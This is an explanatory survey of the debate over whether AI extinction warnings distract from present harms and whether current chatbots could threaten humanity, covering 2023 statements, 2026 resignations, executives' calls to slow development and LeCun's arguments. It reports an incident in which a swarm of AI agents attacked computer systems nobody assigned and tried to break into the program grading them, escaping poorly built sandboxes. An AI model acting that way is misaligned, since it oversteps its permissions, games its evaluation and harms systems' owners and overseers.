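# Whether warnings of AI extinction distract from present harms, and whether current AI systems can threaten humanity

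## What the dispute is about and how it arose

Since the mid-2010s, scientists, company executives and journalists have disagreed about whether warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity distract from harm that AI is already doing. The dispute usually also covers whether the systems in use today could threaten humanity at all. Both questions reached a wide public in 2023. They returned with more force in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that the technology might kill everyone, and the heads of several leading companies called within the week for slower development.

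### The systems and the terms

People on either side of the argument often have different software in mind when they say "AI".

A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an automatic procedure compares the prediction with the real text. It then slightly adjusts billions of numbers inside the program to make the right fragment more likely next time. To write an answer, the finished model picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a language model that developers trained further to hold a conversation. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take many steps toward a task without a person approving each one.

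A recommender system chooses and orders what each user of a platform sees, typically by estimating which post or video that person is most likely to watch, click or share. It need not contain a language model. When critics cite social media as an example of harm from AI, they mostly mean recommender systems, whereas people who warn of extinction are thinking of the successors of today's language models and agents. The critics' other main example, medicine, involves both chatbots, which patients now ask about their health, and programs that hospitals use to read scans or score patients' risks.

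An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could not recover. A permanent loss of control would count even if everyone survived it. A present harm is damage that AI systems already in use have done or are doing to people. Some harms fit neither definition, because the first depends on severity and the second on timing. For example, a large cyberattack by AI agents next year would not be a present harm, and it probably would not be an existential one either.

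### Two separate claims

One of the disputed claims, the distraction argument, is that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or resources that present harms receive. This is a claim about people's choices, such as what newspapers print, what funders pay for and what legislators debate.

The other claim is that current AI systems are not capable of threatening humanity. Its defenders often argue that a chatbot has no consciousness and no goals of its own.

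A person may believe that extinction warnings distract from present harms without believing that current AI systems cannot threaten humanity, or the reverse. A legislator could believe that AI might one day kill everyone and still complain that hearings on extinction took up time set aside for discussing chatbots and children. An engineer could be certain that no present chatbot endangers humanity and still think the warnings harmless, or even useful, because alarm about the future might make voters more willing to support regulating AI now. The two claims also require different evidence. A survey of what people worry about bears only on the distraction argument, and a laboratory test of AI agents bears only on what the systems can do.

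The capability claim also depends heavily on the word "current". Many people who warn of extinction accept that today's systems could not cause the catastrophe they fear. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that nobody was describing AI as an imminent threat on that scale. They wrote that the fear was of systems that would soon be able to improve themselves and would then become much harder to predict or control. Saying that no future system could be dangerous is a much bigger claim than saying that no current system could be, and speakers shift between the two.

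### From 2016 to the summer of 2023

Warnings that AI could cause human extinction are older than today's chatbots. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball points to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and the physicist Stephen Hawking's repeated prophecies. In this literature, superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

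The distraction argument followed soon after. In October 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of technology, and the law professor Ryan Calo published a comment in *Nature* titled *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They complained that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use in places such as courts and hospitals, and they called for studies of how those systems affected the communities living with them. Later versions of the argument have been aimed more at the press, legislators and AI companies than at the research agenda.

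ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, the following March. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it. The signatories asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation, and they also raised concerns about propaganda and the automation of jobs. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on an earlier critique of language models objected that the letter left out harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. They held the people and firms deploying the systems responsible for those harms.

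On 1 May 2023 news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won him a Nobel prize, had left Google. Ball recounts that he wanted to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

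Critics pushed back over the summer. In June, *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a projection of human nature onto machines. In August, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in *Scientific American* that the real harms deserved the attention going to talk of the end of humanity. By then, observers commonly sorted researchers into two communities, though some people work in both: AI ethics, which focused on present harms, and AI safety, which focused on severe risks from advanced systems.

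### September 2026

The argument returned when companies were already discussing a slowdown. In early June 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic published a blog post in favour of the world having the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most advanced AI. In a report published the day before, OpenAI said that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single company or interest group should decide the pace. In early September, OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, also warned that AI could become hard to control.

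On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, aged 27, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. He accused both companies of irresponsibly "gambling with our lives" in their race to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. He added that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, that this was not a marketing stunt, and that senior figures expressed more fear in private than to the press.

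Coxon's charge was narrower than many of the headlines. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate given the pressure of the race, not fake. Coxon said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also held that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

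Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend.) Hubinger said he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

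The three men were stating beliefs, and they had access to unreleased models. VandeHei and Allen urged readers to take the statements seriously but also called them vague and impossible to validate. The forecasts were not quite the same. Coxon spoke of what might happen by 2030, Hubinger of what might happen within a decade, and Marks of a class of outcomes that included extinction among others. On 9 September Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

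Commentators also disagreed about how much weight Coxon himself deserved. Ball thought it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had started the dispute. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, rejected the prediction in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) but defended Coxon. He called it absurd to describe Coxon as entry-level after more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI, and complained that false stories about his career were circulating. Marcus thought Coxon could testify to what people inside the two companies commonly believed, but that some of his other statements were speculative or outside his expertise.

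AI executives then joined the dispute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make their models more capable. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. A swarm of agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to break into the program that was grading their performance.

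Nobody was hurt in the incident and the damage was small. Amodei worried about a more capable swarm with the same misalignment, meaning that it pursued something other than what its developers or users intended. He wrote that in six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a catastrophe well short of extinction, but he expected the possible damage to grow if AI became more powerful without safeguards.

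Amodei was careful to separate "pacing" from stopping. Training and technical progress would go on, but companies would take the time to make each model safe and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. His plan had three parts:

- outside evaluators working inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to at once;
- common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, agreed among companies in democratic countries;
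- an attempt by democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei also argued that a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, and researchers would have had little to study. So he accepts something close to the capability claim for the chatbots of 2023 but thinks it no longer holds.

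Three other AI executives broadly agreed with the essay within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An hour after it appeared, Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI division, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed on the need to pace development, and in an interview released the same day he said OpenAI would delay its stock market flotation beyond 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the essay's direction but said the details needed work. Berkowitz writes that Musk had kept out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the letter of March 2023.

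David Sacks, a technology investor and former official in the Trump administration, was unconvinced and dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, the episode would prove to be another attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the regulation of their own industry to benefit themselves.

In November, Amodei gave Anthropic's first figure for how far it would slow down, in a second essay. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Amodei presented this as an experiment and a small first step. Olle Häggström (2026) found it hopelessly small in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, whose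 only safe course is to stop.

The distraction argument had returned even before the executives spoke. On 10 September, Marcus wrote that AI was already causing harm and that a constant focus on the end of the world had made matters worse. On 14 September Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms, and found it suspicious that the warnings had come just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. Ball, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), made a similar complaint that day and added that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. Two days later Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), described extinction as a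 fantasy that served to attract investment. On 1 October, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argued that executives were marketing their products as all-powerful when the discussion ought to be about faulty and unreliable systems.

Much of this criticism came from the political left, which was divided on the issue. On the same day as Lennard's article, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) argued in *The Nation* that recent reports of AI's destructive power justified fear and aggressive regulation. A month later, the blogger Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) reviewed the motives that critics had attributed to the companies, including a wish to distract from near-term harms, and rejected them all as clearly false.

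## The case that extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Even sincere warnings of extinction could leave less room for other complaints about AI. Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, and Lennard thinks speculating about what executives really believe is a waste of time. Critics describe four ways the warnings might crowd out other complaints: they take up limited public attention, they draw money and lawmakers' time away from other problems, they let executives dominate the debate, and they help companies escape responsibility for damage they have already done.

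### Limited attention

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, gives the fullest account of how extinction warnings could draw attention away from present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, three academics at the Quebec AI institute Mila and a vice president at Google, wrote it in reply to the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. They noted that governments pass only so many laws a year, that academics can study only so many dangers, and that public debate tends to gather around a single subject because people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. They argued that making extinction a global priority would therefore draw effort away from AI's effects on workers, biased decision-making systems, privacy and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments. They expected climate change and pandemics to lose attention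 too.

Scarcity alone does not settle which problem should get less time, since time spent on bias also takes time away from extinction. Richards and colleagues therefore also need to claim that extinction by AI is very unlikely, and that attention to extinction displaces attention to present harms but not the reverse.

Richards and colleagues compare the extinction warning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the punishment for wrongly disbelieving is eternal damnation. If dangers are ranked by multiplying the probability of each by the harm it would do, and extinction counts as infinite harm, then even a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction outranks a disaster that is certain to kill millions. Richards and colleagues object that societies do not set priorities this way. A large asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend little on deflecting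 asteroids because a strike is improbable. The comparison with asteroids holds only if extinction by AI is also improbable. If the probability is as high as Hubinger's estimate, the case for urgency does not depend on treating the harm as infinite.

Those who think extinction is unlikely argue that a hostile superintelligence would have to pass several "checkpoints" at which people could notice the danger and step in. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and network cables. To do without people, a system would first need fully automated mines, power stations, factories and shipping. To kill on a large scale by itself, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction, which governments can refuse to give it. On this view, society can wait, and give extinction higher priority if one of those conditions comes closer to being met.

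Proponents claim that putting extinction first may impair work on known harms, but that the reverse is not true. Training people to recognise AI-assisted scams, for instance, would also give them some protection against a cleverer manipulator later. Rules designed for a superintelligence, however, might do damage in the meantime. Limits on publishing AI models could stop a dangerous one from spreading, but they could also make it harder for outsiders to examine models and harder to prevent monopolies. If researchers had to fill in questionnaires about how their work affected existential risk, they might give less attention to whether their results were reproducible or their models amplified social biases. Much of the argument rests on these hypothetical cases. Without the claim that the harm runs only one way, finite attention is a reason to choose carefully between dangers, but not a reason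 to choose the present ones.

Richards and colleagues objected to ranking extinction by AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they did not want research on existential risk to stop. They thought some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in models, would be useful immediately.

### Money and legislative time

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist known for her research on errors in facial recognition, is more concerned with how extinction warnings affect funding and legislation. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an extract from her book *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini (2023) wrote that she did not believe AI systems by themselves posed an existential risk as superintelligent agents. She pointed instead to systems that wrongly identify people as criminal suspects, robots used in policing, and self-driving cars that fail to track pedestrians. She objected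 that people who call hypothetical harms more important than existing ones shift "valuable resources and legislative attention" away from existing harms, in a passage that the newsletter AIPressRoom reposted.

Buolamwini supports a ban on autonomous weapons, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has long proposed. In an interview with Strickland, *5 Questions for Joy Buolamwini*, she said that the "x-risk" (usually short for existential risk) she worried about was the risk of being "excoded", or harmed by AI systems. She said such systems could kill people slowly by denying them adequate health care, housing and economic opportunity. This is a different subject from human extinction, but if a danger is urgent because it kills people, then a system that wrongly refuses someone medical care belongs in the same discussion.

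Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms at the University of California, Berkeley, complained to Politico in October 2023 about a push in Washington to treat long-term risk as the only thing worth caring about. She asked what evidence supported the claims.

The effect on funding is narrower than the effect on public attention, and either can happen without the other. Voters might go on worrying about biased algorithms while a foundation moved its grants elsewhere. Attention could also shift while funding for work on present harms stayed the same, because new money for research on extinction may come from donors who would never have paid for research on bias. Work on present harms would then only look small by comparison.

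### Who gets to speak

The *Nature* editorial of June 2023 was mainly about who controls the conversation. In the passage that the AI Now Institute reproduced, it argued that doomsday talk allowed a homogeneous group of executives and technologists to dominate discussion of AI's risks and regulation, and left other communities out. It quoted Amba Kak, the institute's director, who said that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert in this conversation". The people building AI are the natural experts on the danger of a future machine of unprecedented power, but a loan applicant knows something about an unfair lending decision that an engineer does not.

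The editors also thought that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged countries to compete for it. They wrote that this competition suits technology companies because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating them. They also said that a real arms race in military AI was already under way and could cause a less discussed kind of catastrophe. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public debate about such risks, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk are not constructive, whereas serious discussion of actual risks is.

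Executives were prominent in the autumn of 2026. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) presents Gebru's October interview alongside two examples of this. On 23 September, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face were among the industry leaders who briefed ambassadors at the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. Six days later, President Trump and technology executives, including Musk, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, signed voluntary safety standards at the White House.

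However, prominence is weaker evidence than it looks. Governments would probably invite the same executives to discuss chatbots and children, since their companies make the chatbots. Richards and colleagues noticed that leading AI ethics researchers had not signed either of the 2023 statements, and regretted that their views were missing. But some of those researchers, including Gebru and Bender, chose not to sign because they disagreed.

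### Relief from accountability

In the last route, extinction warnings change how governments see AI companies. Tobias Osborne, a professor of theoretical physics at Leibniz Universität Hannover, made this argument in a January 2026 essay and in comments to a reporter. According to Business Insider's *Focusing on future AI doom lets companies dodge responsibility today, professor says*, he argued that AI firms present themselves as guardians against the collapse of civilisation, and that governments then treat them "like national-security actors rather than product vendors". A vendor can be sued when its product injures someone, but Osborne said a firm that a government regards as a strategic asset can expect deference, secrecy and subsidies while other people bear the harm.

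The harms Osborne considers neglected include the exploitation of low-paid workers who label training data, the copying of artists' and writers' work without consent, the energy use of data centres, and psychological harm linked to chatbots. He wants policymakers to apply existing law on product liability and the duty of care to AI systems. He also compares predictions of runaway machine intelligence to religious prophecy and says that physical limits on energy rule out such intelligence, but his proposal does not depend on either claim.

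Gebru agrees about the remedy but judges the motive more harshly. In her October interview with Democracy Now!, she accused AI companies of lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation" so that existing laws would not make them liable. A month later, in a podcast interview with Duran (2026), *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she said the warnings carry a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She noted that some of the billionaires who had put money into AI, including Musk and the investor Jaan Tallinn, had talked of existential risk since they first became involved. She recalled that when she asked Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, he answered that it would not kill every human but AI could.

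Gebru also connected the recent warnings with OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public, then said the companies were now using the same warnings as an excuse not to. Both claims may be true, but a motive that explains going public and delaying it equally well is hard to test. Musk has also voiced the same fear consistently since 2015, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he invented it to sell a product.

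Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, emphasises concentrated power, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) follows her in calling the extinction thesis mainly an "ideological distraction" from it. In a 2023 interview with the Guardian, Whittaker said that the people raising the alarm could pause AI if they wanted to. Buolamwini likewise wrote that firms claiming to fear extinction could prove it by not releasing the tools in question. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the one-sentence statement, argued that industry leaders who believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments.

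One answer is the race that Coxon described, in which stopping may seem useless unless others stop too. Even proof that executives were insincere would not show that anyone had neglected a present harm as a result.

Ball's version of the accountability argument is about language and doesn't depend on anyone's motives. After the Hugging Face incident, news reports widely described OpenAI's model as having "gone rogue". A report OpenAI commissioned from an outside agency included descriptions of AI "recruiters" and "coordinators" pursuing projects. Ball contrasts this language with the view of computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were switched off and that engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. In her account, OpenAI had failed to secure a test. A reader who blames the agents has less reason to ask what the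 company owes for its mistake. Still, the two descriptions are compatible, because a company can be at fault for failing to contain a system that behaved dangerously.

### The bioethicists' version

In *AI and the falling sky*, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, five bioethicists combine several of these arguments (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024). They first argue that the technology leaders warning of extinction profit from AI, so a society that relies on them for ethical guidance has a conflict of interest. According to Stanford University's AI Index for 2023, which they cite, authors with industry affiliations produced 71% more publications on AI ethics than academics did between 2014 and 2022.

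They also trace the alarm to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible on the best available evidence, and to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Because future people could vastly outnumber those alive now, a longtermist may judge that preventing extinction outweighs almost any present benefit. Jecker and colleagues report that the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that the view favours moving resources from present concerns, such as global poverty, toward preventing existential risks. Longtermists endorse that choice, but his concession does not show how much money has moved, or that any of it would otherwise have gone to people harmed by AI.

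Their shorter article for general readers, *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, describes a contrast effect in which misinformation or a breach of privacy looks trivial beside the end of humanity. Unlike the effect described in *Noema*, this could happen even if people had attention to spare.

Jecker and colleagues name five harms that they think the contrast hides:

- algorithmic bias, as when GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender in a preliminary study;
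- "hallucinations", or confident falsehoods, such as GPT-4's reply to a patient's question that it had a master's degree in public health and had volunteered with diabetes charities;
- the displacement of human creative work;
- misinformation, including fabricated political advertisements;
- threats to privacy.

The bioethicists say that these harms fall hardest on people who are already disadvantaged. Jecker said in a University of Washington news release, *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, that most people in the technology industry need not worry that a biased algorithm will deny them a job, a bank loan or parole. The paper extends the point to poorer countries, citing a 2018 estimate that an average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique generates none. Developers who train a system on such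 data will tend to overlook the needs of people who do not appear in it.

Unlike many other critics, the bioethicists also argue that talk of catastrophe hides what AI can do for patients. They mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which may speed up drug discovery because most drugs work by binding to proteins. AI can pick out high-risk cases that radiologists might miss on scans. It also helped researchers find two antibiotics, halicin in 2020 and abaucin in 2023, that kill some bacteria resistant to older drugs. Halting or slowing AI could therefore deprive people of treatments. Jecker and colleagues think it reasonable to consider benefits on this scale at least as likely as existential catastrophe, but they do not calculate either probability.

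They also argue that it would be odd to halt AI and do little about antimicrobial resistance, nuclear weapons and climate change, which may be at least as likely to threaten humanity. They recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes extinction by AI seriously together with other existential risks, present harms and possible benefits. The paper gives concrete evidence of harm and benefit, but it relies on reasoning about headlines and incentives to argue that extinction warnings divert attention from present harms.

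### How far the critics agree

People who make the distraction argument differ widely in how seriously they take the danger itself. Gebru thinks claims of existential risk are overblown and told Duran that "magical machine gods don't exist". Richards and colleagues consider extinction possible but extremely unlikely. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say they take long-term risks seriously but that both optimists and pessimists avoid questions of responsibility.

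Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI, worries that talk of an AI apocalypse leaves no room for the many other things that are already going to happen (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*). He also told Mills, "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse." He wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to assist workers instead of replacing them, and a discussion of how a technology that is damaging schools might also become a universal tutor. He complained that journalists listen mainly to people in technology and seldom report the views of workers and managers.

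These differences affect what each critic has to prove. If the chance of extinction is close to zero, as Gebru and Buolamwini suggest in different ways, then any effort the warnings divert is wasted. Mollick thinks the apocalypse deserves worry, so he must accept that some diversion is justified and show that the present amount is too much.

Some people in the AI industry have also made this argument. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, told the Guardian that debating existential risk was unproductive for public policy and distracted from more immediate dangers such as misinformation. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems. Both men worked for companies that build language models, as did Agüera y Arcas at Google when he wrote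 in *Noema*. Commercial interest is a poor guide to which side is right, because firms that expect strict rules on advanced models have a reason to call extinction warnings a distraction, and firms that hope to write those rules have a reason to stress the risk.

### What would have to be true

Extinction warnings divert attention from present harms only if they reduce concern about those harms, or coverage of them, below what it would otherwise have been. More headlines about extinction would not be enough to show this, because the warnings might make people more worried about AI in general. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect on concern by showing 10,800 participants different headlines and then asking about their concerns. This kind of experiment measures public concern, but not how editors and legislators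 respond.

Extinction warnings take money from work on present harms only if grants for research on extinction come from funds that would otherwise have supported work on bias, labour or safety in medicine. They impede legislation on present harms only if bills on catastrophic risk delay or replace it. The argument is weaker if legislatures pass both kinds of bill in the same session, or if one law serves both purposes.

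If executives dominate the debate because of extinction warnings, we would expect them to have a larger share of the seats at hearings on extinction than at hearings on other questions about AI. If the people they displace want the same rules as they do, excluding those people would be unfair but would not change the outcome.

If Osborne is right, governments give companies lighter duties or more protection from lawsuits because they accept the companies' account of the danger. The best evidence would be a regulator, court or legislature that cited catastrophic risk as a reason for leniency. Laws that imposed new duties on the companies because of the same risk would count against him, as would courts that kept holding AI firms liable for ordinary injuries while the firms' executives warned of extinction.

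## The case that current chatbots lack the mind or will to threaten humanity

The distraction argument is easier to accept if current AI systems could not threaten humanity. LeCun is the best-known industry researcher who says they could not. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, a top computing prize, with Hinton and Bengio. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, and he now chairs AMI Labs, which is developing an alternative to language models. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agrees that chatbots have no inner life but is far more worried than LeCun about controlling them.

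### What a chatbot might lack

People who say that a chatbot only predicts words may be denying that it has any of five things:

- Consciousness means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Suleyman's description of the human kind as "our ongoing self-aware subjective experience", which requires self-awareness as well as feeling.
- Understanding can mean grasping what words refer to. It can also mean having an internal picture of the world that is good enough to predict what will happen next.
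- Goals of its own are aims that a system has without anyone having given them to it.
- Agency means selecting actions in pursuit of goals, whether or not the system experiences anything. Planning, or working out a sequence of actions in advance, is a part of agency.
- Continuity means keeping memories and aims over time. The numbers inside a language model normally stay fixed after training, so it carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless other software saves notes and feeds them back.

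A system can have some of these without the others. A chess program chooses moves to win, so it has a narrow kind of agency, but few people think it experiences anything. A newborn baby presumably has experiences but cannot plan. Someone with severe amnesia may plan the next ten minutes competently and then forget the plan.

The phrase "goals of its own" is especially ambiguous, because an agent may get its overall goal from a person and still choose steps toward it that the person never wanted.

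LeCun's argument is mainly about understanding and planning, and he says little about consciousness. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) summarises a talk in which he said language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world.

### LeCun on prediction and planning

LeCun's central idea is the world model. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, an interview in *Dædalus*, he defines this as something that takes the state of the world at one moment and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow. A system with a good world model can plan by trying out sequences of actions inside the model and choosing the one whose predicted result comes closest to its goal. A household robot could work out, without trying it, that pulling on the tablecloth would break the plates.

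According to LeCun, a pure language model adds one fragment of text after another without comparing possible answers to find the best. He also doubts that training on text could produce an adequate world model. A program can give every possible next word a probability because a vocabulary is finite, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. LeCun thinks a system has to learn to ignore the details it cannot predict, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

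In a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google, LeCun compared language models with small children. The Decoder reports his estimate that a model may train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes, roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. Children learn about gravity and solid objects within months, yet no robot can reliably clear a dinner table.

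LeCun said that AI becomes dangerous only if it is autonomous, and that language models do not currently pose an existential threat because they cannot plan intelligently.

Brown disagreed. He compared word prediction to evolution, in which the simple rule of leaving more offspring produced complex animals. He said that language models had solved Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers had found internal pathways for mathematics that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that progress was levelling off, and he warned that AI systems might develop their own goals and deceive people.

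LeCun makes an exception for mathematics and programming. He told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that language models do well in these fields because most of the reasoning is manipulating symbols, but that they will never manage everyday tasks that need common sense and planning. This exception complicates his argument about danger, because an agent that breaks into computers works in code. Such an agent can also run a program and look at the result, so it has less need to predict the result.

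The argument also depends heavily on the word "pure." LeCun accepts that some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose among them, which he calls a "very primitive form" of search. If so, these systems differ from planners only in degree, and LeCun would need to show that their search is still too weak to be dangerous.

### What LeCun says in 2026

After the resignations and incidents of the summer, LeCun still said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed the Hugging Face attack on "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments in which companies test agents. The agents, he said, were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". They had been asked to get a high score on a test, but not to carry out the attack.

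On 12 October LeCun told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that current AI was not smart enough to control humanity. He also claimed that outside mathematics and software, AI mostly reproduces knowledge people already have, according to Park (2026) in the Korean-language report *Yann LeCun: "AI Domination of Humanity Is Science Fiction"*. He expected AI to improve gradually and in many fields, so that no system would suddenly acquire superhuman powers. He said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building a jet aircraft.

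LeCun still sees risks in current agents. In a lecture in April, he complained that almost none of them could predict the results of their actions, and said that acting without such predictions "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). A podcast description in French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* lists among his views that language models are intrinsically unsafe. In LeCun's account, such an agent may well cause accidents, but it is not going to carry out an elaborate plot.

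LeCun has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, since AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion to build systems with world models.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in every domain. At Brown he said that within five years researchers might at best be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. His reassurance about these later systems therefore depends on what goals they would have and how people would build them, not on an inability to plan.

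In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in human evolution because our ancestors were social primates, and intelligence helped them gain rank. As a counterexample, LeCun has cited orangutans, which are clever but, in his view, have no drive to dominate because they are not social. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) similarly treats stories of AI acquiring a will to survive as more revealing about people than about language models.

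LeCun expects people to remain in charge of machines smarter than they are. He compares future AI to a staff of research assistants and says that "we will still be their boss". He has pointed out that politicians and business leaders often employ people smarter than themselves, most of whom do not want their bosses' jobs.

The comparison with staff addresses the fear that intelligence alone would make a machine want power, but not the argument that a machine might seek power as a means to some other goal. An assistant with no desire for the boss's job might still take the keys to the office if the assigned work required it.

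To keep AI systems from pursuing goals by unwanted means, LeCun proposes a design he calls "objective-driven", in which developers would hard-code both the goals and the guardrails that prevent certain actions. He compares the guardrails to the social inhibitions that people evolved. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as wanting systems that are controllable and safe "by design" rather than "by fine-tuning", as language models are.

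Fine-tuning is further training on examples of good and bad answers. LeCun said in Seoul that it can stop a language model from giving dangerous answers. But he told Manyika that it cannot cover the endless supply of unusual questions, and that a model that had seemed brilliant may suddenly produce nonsense when asked one. A guardrail would instead make the system check each plan against a fixed rule before acting, and reject any plan whose predicted result broke the rule.

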